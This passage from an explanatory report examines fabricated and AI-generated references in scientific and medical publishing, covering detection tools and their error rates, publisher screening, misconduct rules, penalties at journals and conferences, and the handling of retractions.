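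Work from a suspected paper mill does get into guidelines. But a Pharmakon paper exists, so a panel member can open it, read its methods and copy out its results. A nonexistent study should be caught when someone tries to open it. The analysis therefore shows that guideline authors don't reliably recognise bad papers, but not that they cite papers without looking for them.

Retracted papers are a closer comparison, because a single search would usually reveal the retraction. In *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer compared the references of 20,553 guidelines with a list of 63,047 retracted publications. They found 107 guidelines that cited a paper more than five years after its retraction. Of the 42 late citations they examined by hand, only two were at all critical of the retracted paper, and none mentioned the retraction. Most of the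 papers were cited as background or as support for claims and recommendations. The list of retracted publications had errors, and the team could not find a retraction notice for four references.

Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, also complains that systematic reviewers, journal editors, literature databases and guideline developers don't always check for retractions. If nobody looked up the cited papers again before publication, nobody would have noticed a nonexistent one at that stage either. The comparison isn't exact, because a panel can cite a retracted paper from a copy downloaded years earlier but can't have a copy of a paper that doesn't exist.

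Real papers with false data have also had more influence than an invented reference could. Tarnorutskaya (2026), in *Недоказательная медицина* ("Non-evidence-based medicine"), recalls the American anaesthesiologist Scott Reuben, an authority on pain after surgery. In 2009 an investigation found falsified data in at least 21 of his publications, which threw doubt on the case for using anti-inflammatory drugs to relieve such pain. Reuben's papers were persuasive because they reported results. A fabricated reference can make a claim seem better supported, but it contains no results that could convince a doctor.

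Nobody has measured harm to patients from fabricated references. Topaz told 林 that his team did not follow patients' treatment, so it could not quantify any harm and would not claim any. He described the danger as a structural risk that medicine underestimates. His position is reasonable, and more careful than his university's release, which said the discovery "directly impacts patients".

Researchers could find out with fairly little work whether guidelines are affected. The method that Besançon and colleagues used would probably not work, because it starts from publications that a database has already recognised, so references to nonexistent papers would be excluded before the comparison. Researchers would have to start from the reference lists as printed. For 500 guidelines from 2025 and 2026 with 100 references each, software could search for the 50,000 titles and leave a few hundred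 to check by hand. The checkers would need to record whether each fabricated reference supported a recommendation or only background information.

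## Checking references before publication

An editor who doubts a reference in a submitted manuscript can ask the author for the cited paper. After publication, the author has less reason to answer, and other people may already have copied the reference. The Lancet letter, as quoted by Retraction Watch, says "publishers should integrate automated reference verification into submission workflows before peer review begins".

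### How many fabricated references get through now

Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that moderators at the preprint server arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts did not exist, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted were in manuscripts that arXiv accepted. The moderators use some automated screening but don't audit reference lists, so they probably stopped the remaining 21.2% mostly because those manuscripts had other faults.

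Journals did no better with the manuscripts they accepted. The same team took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and traced them to their published versions in PubMed Central. 85.3% of the nonexistent references were still there, even after editors and usually peer reviewers had seen the papers.

That second figure covers only preprints that some journal eventually published. Manuscripts that every journal turned down can't be traced to a published version, so journals may keep out more than the remaining 14.7%. Joe Shockman of Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that his company's tool flags about ten times as many suspect references in submissions as in publications, which they take as a sign that publishers catch a large proportion. Both findings can be true, because journals can remove flagged references without checking whether the cited papers exist. They reject many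 weak manuscripts outright, and copy-editors correct wrong years and misspelled names, which the tool also flags.

Some articles also skip peer review. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) reports that the two editors of a Taylor & Francis journal published an opinion piece on academic freedom in their own journal in May 2026. The piece contained several fake references, and the publisher is investigating. A check that runs on every file, whoever wrote it, would also cover editorials and commentaries.

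### The steps of a check

A journal's check has six steps, and each has a characteristic fault.

| Step | What happens | Usual fault |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | A program copies the reference list out of the manuscript | In a PDF, columns and page breaks run entries together |
| Parse | It splits each entry into authors, title, journal, year and identifier | An unfamiliar style puts the journal's name in the title field |
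| Look up | It searches several databases | The work is in none of them, or a database blocks automated queries |
| Compare | It scores the closest record against the printed entry | Shortened titles fail, and invented titles that resemble real ones pass |
| Review | A person searches the web and the journal's archive | The person gives up on a thesis or a small regional journal |
| Query | The editor asks the author for a copy or a working link | The author substitutes a real paper without reading it |

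Suppose a manuscript cites an invented paper, "Melatonin dose and recovery after consecutive night shifts: a multicentre trial", in volume 44 of a real journal, starting on page 310. The closest match in the databases is Lindqvist and Moreau's trial, which has a much shorter title. A person then opens volume 44, finds an unrelated article on page 310, and writes to the manuscript's author. Nature's journalists checked suspicious references in much the same way.

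A journal can avoid much of the trouble in the first two steps because it can ask the author for a Word or LaTeX file or an export from reference-management software. The lookup is harder to fix. Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science told Naddaf and Quill that the details in large databases don't always match those on publishers' websites, and that a missing DOI makes a paper hard for a program to identify. Among the publications that the journalists could not settle, some cited articles in regional journals in languages other than English.

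When an editor queries a reference that doesn't exist, the author can replace it with any real paper on the subject without reading it. The reference list would then pass every later automated check. Editors could reduce this risk by asking the author to quote the passage in the new source that supports the claim.

A journal would have to check references again in the version it is about to publish, since authors add references during revision. Badalova and Mayr mention that the organisers of ACL 2026, a conference on language processing, found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers when they checked the final versions.

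### Five tools and 104 references

The most direct comparison of the available programs is a July 2026 test by Badalova and Mayr of GESIS, a German social-science institute. They verified each of the 104 references in three documents by hand.

The table gives the five tools' recall on the 33 faulty references and their specificity on the 71 sound ones.

| Tool | Faulty references flagged | Recall | Sound references accepted | Specificity |
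|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 97% | 35 | 49% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 94% | 37 | 52% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 88% | 43 | 61% |
| HalRef | 24 | 73% | 18 | 25% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 55% | 51 | 72% |

HalRef flagged 75% of the sound references and 73% of the faulty ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart in this test. This may be because HalRef expects PDFs in the two-column layout of ACL conferences, or a ready-made bibliography file. HalluCiteChecker accepted more of the sound references than any other tool, but it would probably do worse in a medical journal, because it relies on local copies of three databases that cover mainly computer science, physics and mathematics. None of them would contain a genuine reference to a nursing trial, for example. Hallucinator is the only one of the five tools that searches PubMed directly, though most of the others reach medical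 papers through Crossref and OpenAlex.

The test is very small. The Wilson formula used earlier gives a range of 85% to 99% for RefChecker's recall and 38% to 61% for its specificity. Even these ranges are too narrow, because 65 of the references, including 26 of the faulty ones, came from a single document. This also means that one badly parsed list could have decided the ranking.

"Faulty" also covers much more than fabrication. The 33 include wrong titles, authors, journals and DOIs, and wrong publication status, such as a preprint cited as an article. A tool with 97% recall on this mixture might have higher or lower recall on fabricated references alone. The broad definition suits an editor who wants clean reference lists, but recall measured this way is weak evidence of how well these tools would have done at the Lancet audit's task.

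Other tests don't measure specificity. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a reference checker on the website AtomGPT and tests it on 100 fabricated references that GPTZero had confirmed in papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference. Every reference in the test was fake, so a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score. *Hallucination Detector* acknowledges that the design measures recall and not precision. Anyone choosing a tool for a journal needs both figures, and the next calculation shows that specificity matters more than one might expect.

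### What a flag is worth

Take 1,000 manuscripts with 40 references each, and suppose that one manuscript in 277 contains a fabricated reference, as in the published papers of early 2026. Three or four manuscripts are then affected. If a tool wrongly flags genuine references independently of one another, the chance that a sound manuscript gets at least one flag is

1 − specificity⁴⁰

At 99.9% specificity, the figure is 3.9%, or about 39 sound manuscripts. The table shows other levels of specificity, based on an assumed five minutes for a person to resolve each flag.

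| Specificity | Genuine references flagged | Sound manuscripts with a flag | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 40 | 39 | 3 |
| 98.7% | 520 | 406 | 43 |
| 72% | 11,200 | all 996 | 930 |
| 49% | 20,400 | all 996 | 1,700 |

At the 49% rate it had in the GESIS test, RefChecker would flag about 20 genuine references in every manuscript. Editors would learn nothing from seeing that a manuscript had flags, and would soon stop reading them.

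The upper rows are realistic, though. The false alarms in the conference audit by Xu and colleagues imply a specificity of about 99.9%. The 98.7% is what the specificity would be if every flag had been wrong in GPTZero's screening of submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for people to check, its co-founder Alex Cui told Naddaf and Quill. Neither figure comes with a recall, and a program can reach a high specificity by letting doubtful references through.

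The easiest way to improve a mediocre tool is to add a second search. If the first search misses 1% of genuine references, and a search of other sources then finds nine out of ten of those, the false-alarm rate drops to 0.1%. The gain is smaller when both searches fail for the same reason, such as a garbled title.

Even at 99.9% specificity, only about one flagged manuscript in 12 would contain a fabricated reference. A flag is therefore a reason to look for the cited paper and, if it can't be found, to ask the author, but not to reject the manuscript automatically. A journal that rejected every flagged manuscript would wrongly reject about 39, along with the three or four that contained fabricated references.

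Requiring two flags before acting would nearly eliminate false alarms. At 99.9% specificity, fewer than one sound manuscript in 1,000 would get two false flags by chance, although parsing errors often occur together, which would raise that number. But the rule would miss every paper with only one fabricated reference, and at least 65% of the affected papers in the Lancet audit had exactly one. It would be better to use the number of flags to decide which manuscripts to check first.

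The odds that a flag is right also depend on how common fabrication is among submissions, and it is surely more common there than among published papers. If it were ten times as common, the check would flag 36 affected manuscripts and 38 sound ones, so a flag would be right about half the time. The rate at some journals may be much higher than that. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references.

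### What publishers do

Johnston runs each manuscript through iThenticate, a plagiarism detector that compares text with published work. A genuine reference normally matches other papers' bibliographies word for word, so she looks for references that match only in part and checks those by hand.

Larger publishers have begun to screen every submission. Sabine Kleinert, deputy editor of The Lancet, told 林 that the journal automatically screens manuscripts on arrival for references that existing databases cannot confirm, and that editors cross-check references again later. She warned that current tools cannot always recognise highly realistic AI-generated references. A database search should flag an invented title however convincing it is, because the title won't be in PubMed. Realism does matter when a reference combines pieces of real papers, which a lenient comparison may accept, and when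 a person decides which flags to pursue.

MDPI, a large open-access publisher, announced in June 2026 that its in-house system Ethicality now screens all manuscripts, about 2,000 a day. According to *MDPI rolls out AI-powered ethics checks across all submissions*, the system looks for fake references among many other problems, and editors or integrity staff review every flagged case before anyone acts. The announcement gives no error rates, but if each manuscript had 40 references, the system would check 80,000 a day. At 99.9% specificity, staff would have to clear about 80 false alarms a day, which is manageable, but at 98.7% they would have to clear more than 1,000.

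Frontiers also built its own tool, which flags possible reference problems in around 5% of manuscripts, including irrelevant and retracted sources. Elena Vicario, its head of research integrity, told Naddaf and Quill that not all of the flagged problems are real. A headline in National Business Daily, 林's newspaper, identifies Frontiers as the publisher of the cancer-journal article in which 60% of the checked references were allegedly fabricated. If the tool was in use when that manuscript was submitted, either it missed an easy case or somebody ignored its flags, but Naddaf and Quill don't say when Frontiers introduced it.

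Other publishers have bought a tool or are still choosing one. IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's software across all the journals it owns. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it was investing in "technology, specialist staff and processes", and that it returns manuscripts with doubtful references to their authors. PLOS was "exploring options for system-wide reference integrity screening". A spokesperson for the Science family of journals told the news site STAT that the journals already check references automatically and had found no fabricated ones in their published papers (reported in 李想俣 and 梅宝, 2026, *谁的锅？* ["Whose fault?"]).

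*Elsevier expands article submission screening tool to strengthen research credibility* (2026) announces integrity screening in nearly 2,000 journals, but the problems it names are unauthorised authorship changes and editors' conflicts of interest, not false references. Elsevier and four other publishers told Naddaf and Quill that they check references during screening and editing, yet the Nature analysis found suspect references at all five. None of the publishers' statements gives the recall or specificity of these checks, so outsiders can't tell how thorough they are.

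Authors could check their references before they submit, which would spare editors much of this work. CheckIfExist is free and accepts a single reference or a whole manuscript, and the French research agency CNRS gives its scientists a similar tool called bibCheck. In *Comparison of reference management software with new artificial intelligence-based tools*, Jin, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that EndNote, Mendeley and Zotero, the programs most researchers use to manage references, organise and format them without verifying that the works exist. They view CiteWell, a newer product that compares references with PubMed, more favourably. Authors would still have to confirm books and most conference papers by hand.

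### What compulsory DOIs would solve

Several readers who commented on the Retraction Watch report thought there was a simple solution. They argued that journals could require a DOI or PubMed link for every reference and check the links automatically.

Spinellis (2026) proposes a more careful version in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*. Authors would embed in the manuscript the official record for each DOI, from the agency that registered it. A program would request the same record from the agency and compare the two, which would immediately expose any invented data. It would then measure how closely the printed reference matches the record. Editors could use the share of references without a DOI to see how many still need a manual check.

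The second comparison is essential because a journal that only checked whether the links worked would have caught just 12 of the 33 invented papers that GPT-4o cited with DOIs in the test by Linardon and colleagues. When the program compares titles, it again has to distinguish a shortened title from an invented one, but it has to consider only one record instead of a whole database.

A recent retraction shows where the embedded record would help most. PNAS withdrew a commentary on the ageing brain in July 2026 because most of its dozen or so references could not be found. According to 李想俣 and 梅宝, the authors had given Microsoft Copilot the PubMed numbers of their sources, asked it to format them as references, and did not check the results. The numbers were correct, so if they had stayed attached to the references, a simple comparison would have revealed the errors.

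These checks work only if the author supplies the identifier. If software adds it during typesetting, an invented reference may end up with a real paper's number, as probably happened to many in the Lancet audit. Older articles, books, reports and some small journals have no DOI. A journal could accept an ISBN or a web address for those, but a strict DOI requirement would make it harder to cite legitimate sources from poorer publishers. One commenter suggested that Crossref waive its fees for those publishers. Someone in the same thread pointed out that the Lancet letter's own reference list has no DOIs.

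Spinellis doubts that better checking is worth the effort. He argues that many references are there only to make a paper look scholarly, and that AI can now produce such lists with almost no work. He wants journals to ask for fewer references, each tied to a claim. Shorter lists would be easier to check, but his argument suits a computer-science paper better than a medical review, whose readers need to see all the relevant studies.

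### Real papers cited for claims they do not make

None of the checks so far would catch a paper that cites Lindqvist and Moreau's trial as proof that melatonin lengthens nurses' sleep, even though the trial found no effect. Hosseini told Retraction Watch that AI-generated citations of this general kind are the "bigger and more important problem". Zhao and colleagues agree that real papers cited for claims they don't make are more common and harder to detect.

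Such citations can do lasting harm. In *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) recall a 1980 letter by Porter and Jick in The New England Journal of Medicine, which later authors widely cited as evidence that opioids carried a low risk of addiction. All of those citations would have passed a check that only confirms the reference exists.

Better language models may not remove the problem. In 2025, Wu and colleagues examined whether seven models' answers were supported by the sources they cited. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), 50–90% of the responses were not fully supported, and for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support. GPT-4o is now an old model, but even when a chatbot cites only real papers, an author still has to check whether those papers support its claims.

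To check whether a source supports the sentence citing it, a program has to work out what the sentence attributes to the source, which is often unclear. In "Night work shortens sleep, but melatonin lengthens it [12], so hospitals should provide it," reference 12 is cited only for the middle clause. He and colleagues use a language model to extract that clause and rewrite it as a statement about the source: "The study found that melatonin lengthens sleep." A model then picks up to ten relevant sentences from the cited paper, and a classifier compares them with the statement.

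They sort citations into six categories. A citation is a major error if the source is unrelated, is on the subject but doesn't discuss the claim, is misreported, or contradicts the claim. It is a minor error if the source supports only part of the claim, and otherwise it is accurate. The melatonin citation would be a contradiction. Three experts labelled 1,444 citations from information science this way. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Since trained people disagree on some citations, no program can agree with all of them on every citation.

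Rewriting the claim before classification improved all 18 classifiers the team tried. Macro F1, which combines precision and recall and weights each category equally, rose by an average of 12% for smaller language-processing models and 10% for generative ones. Most of the improvement came from finding better evidence in the cited paper.

In medicine, the first obstacle to checking a reference is often getting the cited paper. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a prototype that checks whether references exist, downloads the cited papers and judges whether they support each claim. The prototype obtained the full text of 86% of references in computer science but only 35% in biomedicine. Across all fields, more than half of the papers it failed to get had no free copy. A publisher with its own archive and subscriptions could get more of them.

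The prototype's verdicts matched a human annotator's in 71% of cases across eight complete manuscripts. If that accuracy held in biomedicine, the prototype would reach a correct verdict on only about a quarter of references (0.35 × 0.71). A typical run in the team's tests took 11 minutes.

Its most common mistake was to underrate the support for a claim. Of 118 claims that the annotator considered supported, it rated 25 (21%) as only partly supported. Baethge and Jergas found errors in about 17% of quotations in medical papers. At these rates, a manuscript with 100 quotations would contain about 17 wrong ones, and a tool like this would also flag about 17 of the 83 correct ones. Even if it caught every error, about half of its warnings would be false. Checking each warning would mean reading part of a paper instead of searching for a title.

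Editors could limit that work to the claims that matter most. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a system that selects a paper's most important referenced statements, one per 10,000 characters, up to ten. It gives a language model each statement with the cited paper and instructs the model to ignore any other information about that paper. This is similar to Hosseini and Resnik's idea of focusing on the references that a paper's conclusions depend on. However, the system downloads the cited papers from arXiv, which has few clinical trials.

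## Setting rules and penalties for authors

An editor can confirm that a cited paper doesn't exist, but can't tell from the manuscript how the reference got there. Suppose three authors each cite the invented "Melatonin dose and recovery after consecutive night shifts: a multicentre trial". The first took it from a chatbot and missed it when checking the whole reference list. The second took it from a chatbot and checked nothing. The third made it up to support a claim. The first was careless, the second reckless and the third dishonest, so anyone writing a rule has to decide whether to distinguish between them or treat them alike.

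Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct "includes an element of intent" and that the author's institution decides whether a case qualifies. This makes practical sense because a university can ask for drafts, emails and chat logs, while a journal sees only what the author sends.

### The US definition of misconduct

Most US agencies that fund research follow a definition from 2000. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, explain that it covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism but not honest error. Fabrication means "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". To find someone guilty, an institution has to establish three things:

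- The act departed significantly from the accepted practices of the research community.
- The researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
- The evidence makes the allegation more likely true than not.

Recklessness is therefore enough for a finding of misconduct, which makes the US test broader than Hoch's "element of intent" if that phrase is read literally. But Resnik and Hosseini write that institutions have based a finding on recklessness alone in only a few cases.

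HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) updated the rules for institutions with federal health-research funding, which have had to follow them since 1 January 2026. According to *Research Misconduct*, a summary by the law firm Foley, recklessness now means "indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". An earlier draft used the phrase "without proper caution despite a known risk". The change matters for someone like Topaz, who may have lacked proper caution when he missed a false reference in his commentary, but was not indifferent, since he had checked every reference.

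A US university assesses an allegation and then holds an inquiry, which normally takes up to 90 days, before any full investigation. HHS's draft rule would have barred universities from finding honest error before that investigation. HHS dropped the restriction after commenters called it unfair to researchers and institutions, so a university can clear a merely careless author without a full investigation.

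The requirement about accepted practices could also protect some authors. Tay cites the *GhostCite* study's survey of 97 researchers, in which 41.5% copied ready-made reference entries without checking them. An accused author could argue that a habit this common is not a significant departure from accepted practices. The argument is weaker if the author copied from a chatbot rather than a publisher's website.

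### When a reference counts as data

Even when an author is reckless, an invented reference is fabrication in the legal sense only if it is data or a result. Resnik and Hosseini used to think fabricated references were not misconduct, but they now believe some are.

Resnik and Hosseini start from a US government definition of research data as recorded facts that scientists accept as "necessary to validate research findings". Most references give credit, supply background or justify a method, so they aren't research data. But in a review article, or in a study that measures patterns in the literature, the cited papers are the material under study. They imagine a systematic review that finds a particular drug reaction in five of 100 articles. If a chatbot invented those five, the finding would be based on made-up data. An author who used the chatbot's references without checking them would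 be guilty of misconduct because they were indifferent to a well-known risk.

This argument is convincing for a systematic review, where an invented study could change the result. It is less clear for a narrative review, where many references are only background. Even if every reference in a review counted as data, the argument would apply only to reviews, which were fewer than one in five of the affected papers in the Lancet audit, and to any studies of the literature itself.

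The argument also depends on how well known the risk is. As more people learn that the best recent models rarely invent references, authors will find it easier to claim they reasonably trusted the tool.

The number of fabricated references can help show whether an author checked them. In one article, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. If its authors had done a check that caught half of all fabrications, they would have started with about 36 and found 18. After finding that many, they could hardly have trusted the rest of the list, so they far more likely didn't check. A single fabricated reference in a long list is much weaker evidence that nobody checked, because a conscientious author can miss one.

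Resnik and Hosseini expect some to object that universities would be overwhelmed with allegations. They reply that they are not asking anyone to audit old papers, and that most fabricated references would not qualify as misconduct. They want publishers to report cases to institutions where appropriate, and institutions to match the penalty to the nature and frequency of the offence.

### Rules that don't require a misconduct finding

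Preprint servers, conferences and journals can turn a paper away without proving misconduct. The table gives six of their rules.

| Organisation | Date | Trigger | Penalty | Safeguard for authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | May 2026 | "Incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as a fabricated reference | One-year ban, then restrictions | A section chair confirms the case; authors can appeal |
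| ACL 2026 | Before the July 2026 conference | References to nonexistent work in the final version | Withdrawal of acceptance | Senior organisers check every flag |
| EMNLP 2026 | Announced March 2026, applied August | One nonexistent title, or three references with at least half the authors wrong | Rejection and possible exclusion | An ethics committee receives the cases |
| EACL 2027 | For the 2027 conference | Any unverifiable reference | Possible rejection and exclusion of all authors for 2027 and 2028 | Senior organisers check every flag |
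| The Lancet | Described July 2026 | "Inappropriate" AI-invented references | Rejection, even after initial acceptance | Editors look into suspect references |
| *Science Technology and Engineering* (China) | October 2026 | Confirmed fabricated references | Rejection and a ban of three to five years, or permanently, for all authors | The journal must confirm the case first |

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced its penalty on X. According to 404 Media, he argued that if authors clearly did not check a language model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". His other examples of clear evidence included a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes and a note to fill in real numbers. Authors can appeal, according to The Next Web.

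Dietterich wrote that after the ban, authors could post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue had already accepted. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder rule to CERN Courier (2026). He said authors can ask for reinstatement after the one-year ban, and only some have to submit peer-reviewed work first. That requirement typically ends after three such papers.

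ACL applied its rule unusually late, after it had accepted papers. The organisers had already rejected many submissions in which reviewers found nonexistent references. They then ran an automated check on the final versions of accepted papers, which no longer had to be anonymous, and people confirmed each flagged reference. The organisers rejected more than 100 of these papers, although they knew that some authors might already have made travel plans. The rule applied whether a person or a language model had invented the reference. Authors can resubmit rejected papers through the normal process, but the organisers did not mention an appeal in their statement.

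NeurIPS had been more lenient a few months earlier, after GPTZero found fabricated references in its accepted papers. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes a board statement that NeurIPS was "actively monitoring developments" and takes this as a sign that the board did not know what to do.

At The Lancet, deputy editor Sabine Kleinert told 林 that editors tell authors why they rejected the manuscript. If the problem is widespread, they may also contact the authors' institution and suggest better training in using AI, which is much milder than alleging misconduct.

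Unlike PLOS, the Chinese journal itself declares fabricated references serious misconduct. 岳怀让 (2026), in *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现* ("AI-invented historical sources and fabricated references are appearing frequently"), reports that the journal may also notify the author's employer and funders. Its definition also covers padding a reference list with works the author hasn't read, which would be much harder to prove.

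Two international bodies could make such rules more consistent. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes authorship criteria that many medical journals use, and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journals on misconduct. The Lancet belongs to both. But Kleinert said publishers still need to agree on how to handle fabricated references once they find them, which suggests they had no common approach to penalties in July 2026.

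### Strict or lenient penalties

The main argument for strict rules is that authors are responsible for everything they sign. arXiv's code of conduct, as FlowingData (2026) quotes it, holds them responsible "irrespective of how the contents were generated". Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of JAMA journals, take the same view in a commentary published with the Lancet letter. They favour retracting any paper with an AI-invented reference, partly because it might make other authors check more carefully. A strict rule also spares editors from guessing what an author was thinking.

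Without formal rules, authors may face informal penalties that they can't contest. A peer reviewer who commented on the Retraction Watch report finds fabricated references every week and keeps a private blacklist of authors and journals. An author on that list would have no way to know about it.

Strict rules are hardest to defend when they punish every co-author. A statistician who analysed the trial data may not see the reference list until the final draft. ACL bases its authorship policy on the ICMJE criteria, which require authors to be accountable for all aspects of the work in ensuring that questions of accuracy or integrity are "appropriately investigated and resolved". A co-author can meet that duty by helping to correct the list, so the criterion doesn't by itself justify banning everyone on the paper.

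arXiv already makes some exceptions. It usually holds all co-authors responsible, but not those whose names someone added without their consent. If the paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves the main penalty to the collaboration and may suspend only the person who submitted it.

False flags are another danger, because the checking tools that Badalova and Mayr tested flagged many genuine references. To guard against such errors, ICLR acts only when a senior reviewer finds concrete evidence. Human confirmation removes much of the risk, but an appeal is still useful because the author may have a copy of an obscure paper that nobody else could find.

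Topaz thinks honest mistakes account for many of the papers with one or two fabricated references. A colleague of Spinellis, quoted in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, goes further and compares invented references to typos that don't change a paper's conclusions. That comparison is too generous, because a reader can usually find the source despite a typo. Still, one invented background reference doesn't invalidate a trial's results.

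Some publishers and conferences try to match the penalty to the offence. Taylor & Francis usually rejects a manuscript if doubtful references make up more than a small share of the list or seriously affect the manuscript, and otherwise returns it to the authors. Repeated offences across papers also matter, as in the cluster of 11 papers that The Decoder describes.

Under a sensible rule, journals would reject or return any manuscript with a confirmed fabricated reference, whatever the author's intent, because an honest author can fix the list with little effort. Bans should require stronger grounds, such as many fabricated references, repeated cases or evidence that the author knew the references were fabricated. They should apply to the people who prepared or approved the list, where they can be identified.

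### Whether penalties change behaviour

A penalty works only if authors expect it to affect them. As a simple model, suppose an author checks the references when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the author's own estimate of the chance that the list contains a fabricated reference, d is the chance that somebody will catch it, L is the hours of work the author would lose to the penalty, and c is the time needed to check. Checking 40 references at a minute each takes 40 minutes. If p is 5% and d is 20%, checking is worthwhile only if the author would lose more than about 67 hours to the penalty. If d rises to 90%, 15 hours is enough, so better detection can replace a harsher penalty.

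But an author who trusts the chatbot and puts p at one in 1,000 would need to fear losing more than 3,300 hours at the lower detection rate, well over a year's work. Penalties alone will do little to change the behaviour of authors who don't think they have a problem. Telling them about the risk, or showing them a flagged reference when they submit, might do more.

The Times Higher Education headline *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* reflects a common doubt about whether arXiv can enforce its rule. The scale of the problem supports that doubt. The Cornell-led team estimated that arXiv papers from August 2025 contained 3,353 fabricated references. Even if each affected paper had three, full enforcement would have meant suspensions over more than 1,000 papers from that month.

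EMNLP provides early, indirect evidence on whether penalties deter authors from inventing references. Its March call for papers, carried by LINGUIST List as *2026 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing*, warned that authors could be excluded from the 2026 and 2027 conferences if their submissions contained invented references. EMNLP still rejected 258 submissions, with 1,166 authors, for unverifiable references, according to *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026), a blog post by Paperpal, which sells a reference checker. None of those authors could resubmit the rejected paper to the 2026 conference, and the organisers planned to recommend further limits in 2027 for the 35 who had more than one paper rejected.

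The warning didn't end the problem, and the figures can't show whether it deterred any authors. Sakai and colleagues found more than 100 affected papers among those accepted at EMNLP 2025, whereas the 258 were submissions, and the two counts used different checks and definitions. Rejections could rise even as authors became more careful, if detection improved.

To measure whether a rule deters fabricated citations, researchers would need to run the same check on all submissions before and after it took effect, then compare the change with the change at similar venues that have no such rule. The Cornell-led team has already examined arXiv's accepted and rejected manuscripts from before its ban, so the earlier data for such a study exist. Researchers would also have to follow the rejected papers, because an author who fears a ban at one venue may submit the same unchecked reference list to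 another.

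## Correcting papers already published

When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers (all but about 45), according to Columbia Nursing. Topaz told ThePrint that most people assume someone is checking, but that action remains very rare.

Retraction Watch reports that the figure comes from the Retraction Watch Database "and elsewhere". The database's staff collect retraction notices from journals in every field, so a program can look up each affected paper there. They cover corrections less thoroughly, and the published accounts don't name the other sources, which might include the missing corrections. The accounts also don't give the reasons for the 45 actions, so a journal could have retracted one of those papers over manipulated images without noticing the fabricated references.

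Even if 360 of the papers were false alarms with no fabricated references, the 45 would still be under 2% of the rest.

Many of the papers were very new. The audit's yearly shares imply that about 2,100 of the 2,810 came out in 2025 or the first seven weeks of 2026. Journals are slow even after somebody complains. On PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, 20,784 papers had comments before they were retracted. The median wait from first comment to retraction was 10 months, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*. That median excludes papers on which the journal never acted.

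In a Boston University article, Howard Bauchner, who works at the university and co-wrote the commentary published with the audit, explained some of the delay. He said journals don't routinely give authors a deadline, and authors may ignore a query, dispute the allegation or keep asking for more time.

Still, the papers' age explains only part of the inaction. About 700 of them date from 2023 and 2024. Even if all 45 actions were on these older papers, publishers had not acted on about 94% of them. Probably nobody had noticed most of the fabricated references, since a typical affected paper has only one or two.

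### What a journal can publish

A journal has three main kinds of notice.

| Notice | Usual reason | What a later reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | An error that leaves the findings intact | Which detail was wrong, and that the paper still stands |
| Expression of concern | An unfinished or inconclusive investigation | That there is a serious doubt about the paper |
| Retraction | Unreliable findings or serious misconduct | That nobody should rely on the paper, which normally stays online with a warning |

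The journal normally publishes the notice as a separate item with its own DOI. PubMed creates a record for the notice and links it to the article's record, which shows a prominent warning if the journal has retracted the article. The publisher has to register the notice with Crossref and enter the DOI of the article it updates. If the publisher doesn't do this, software that relies on the publisher's entry won't flag the article.

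Crossref also has a second source, the Retraction Watch Database, which is now part of it and held more than 60,000 retractions by September 2025 (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2025). The database also supplies the retraction alerts in EndNote, Zotero and two other programs (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2023), so a researcher who saved a paper years ago can still get a warning.

All this depends on the publisher issuing a notice. Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity*, describe publishers that change articles after publication without any indication. A publisher could easily do this with a fabricated reference by replacing the entry on the journal's website, and readers of the earlier version would never learn that the source was invented. Such a paper could also be counted among the 98.4%, because there would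 be no notice to find.

Even a formal notice can leave it unclear how much a paper's references contributed to its retraction. In May 2026 the Journal of Medical Ethics retracted a paper about bias in AI-driven pharmaceutical practices, whose only author was an American high-school student. According to the notice, *Retraction*, the author had used generative AI to identify and understand sources and had not adequately verified them. The notice also cites evidence of peer-review manipulation as a reason for the retraction, so a reader can't tell whether the references alone would have been enough.

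### When to retract

Bauchner and his co-author, Frederick Rivara, want journals to retract every paper found to contain a fabricated reference. *Tip of the Iceberg* quotes them as calling such a reference "consistent with research misconduct". They argue that authors are responsible for the whole paper and that retractions would probably act as a deterrent, and they also point to declining public trust in science.

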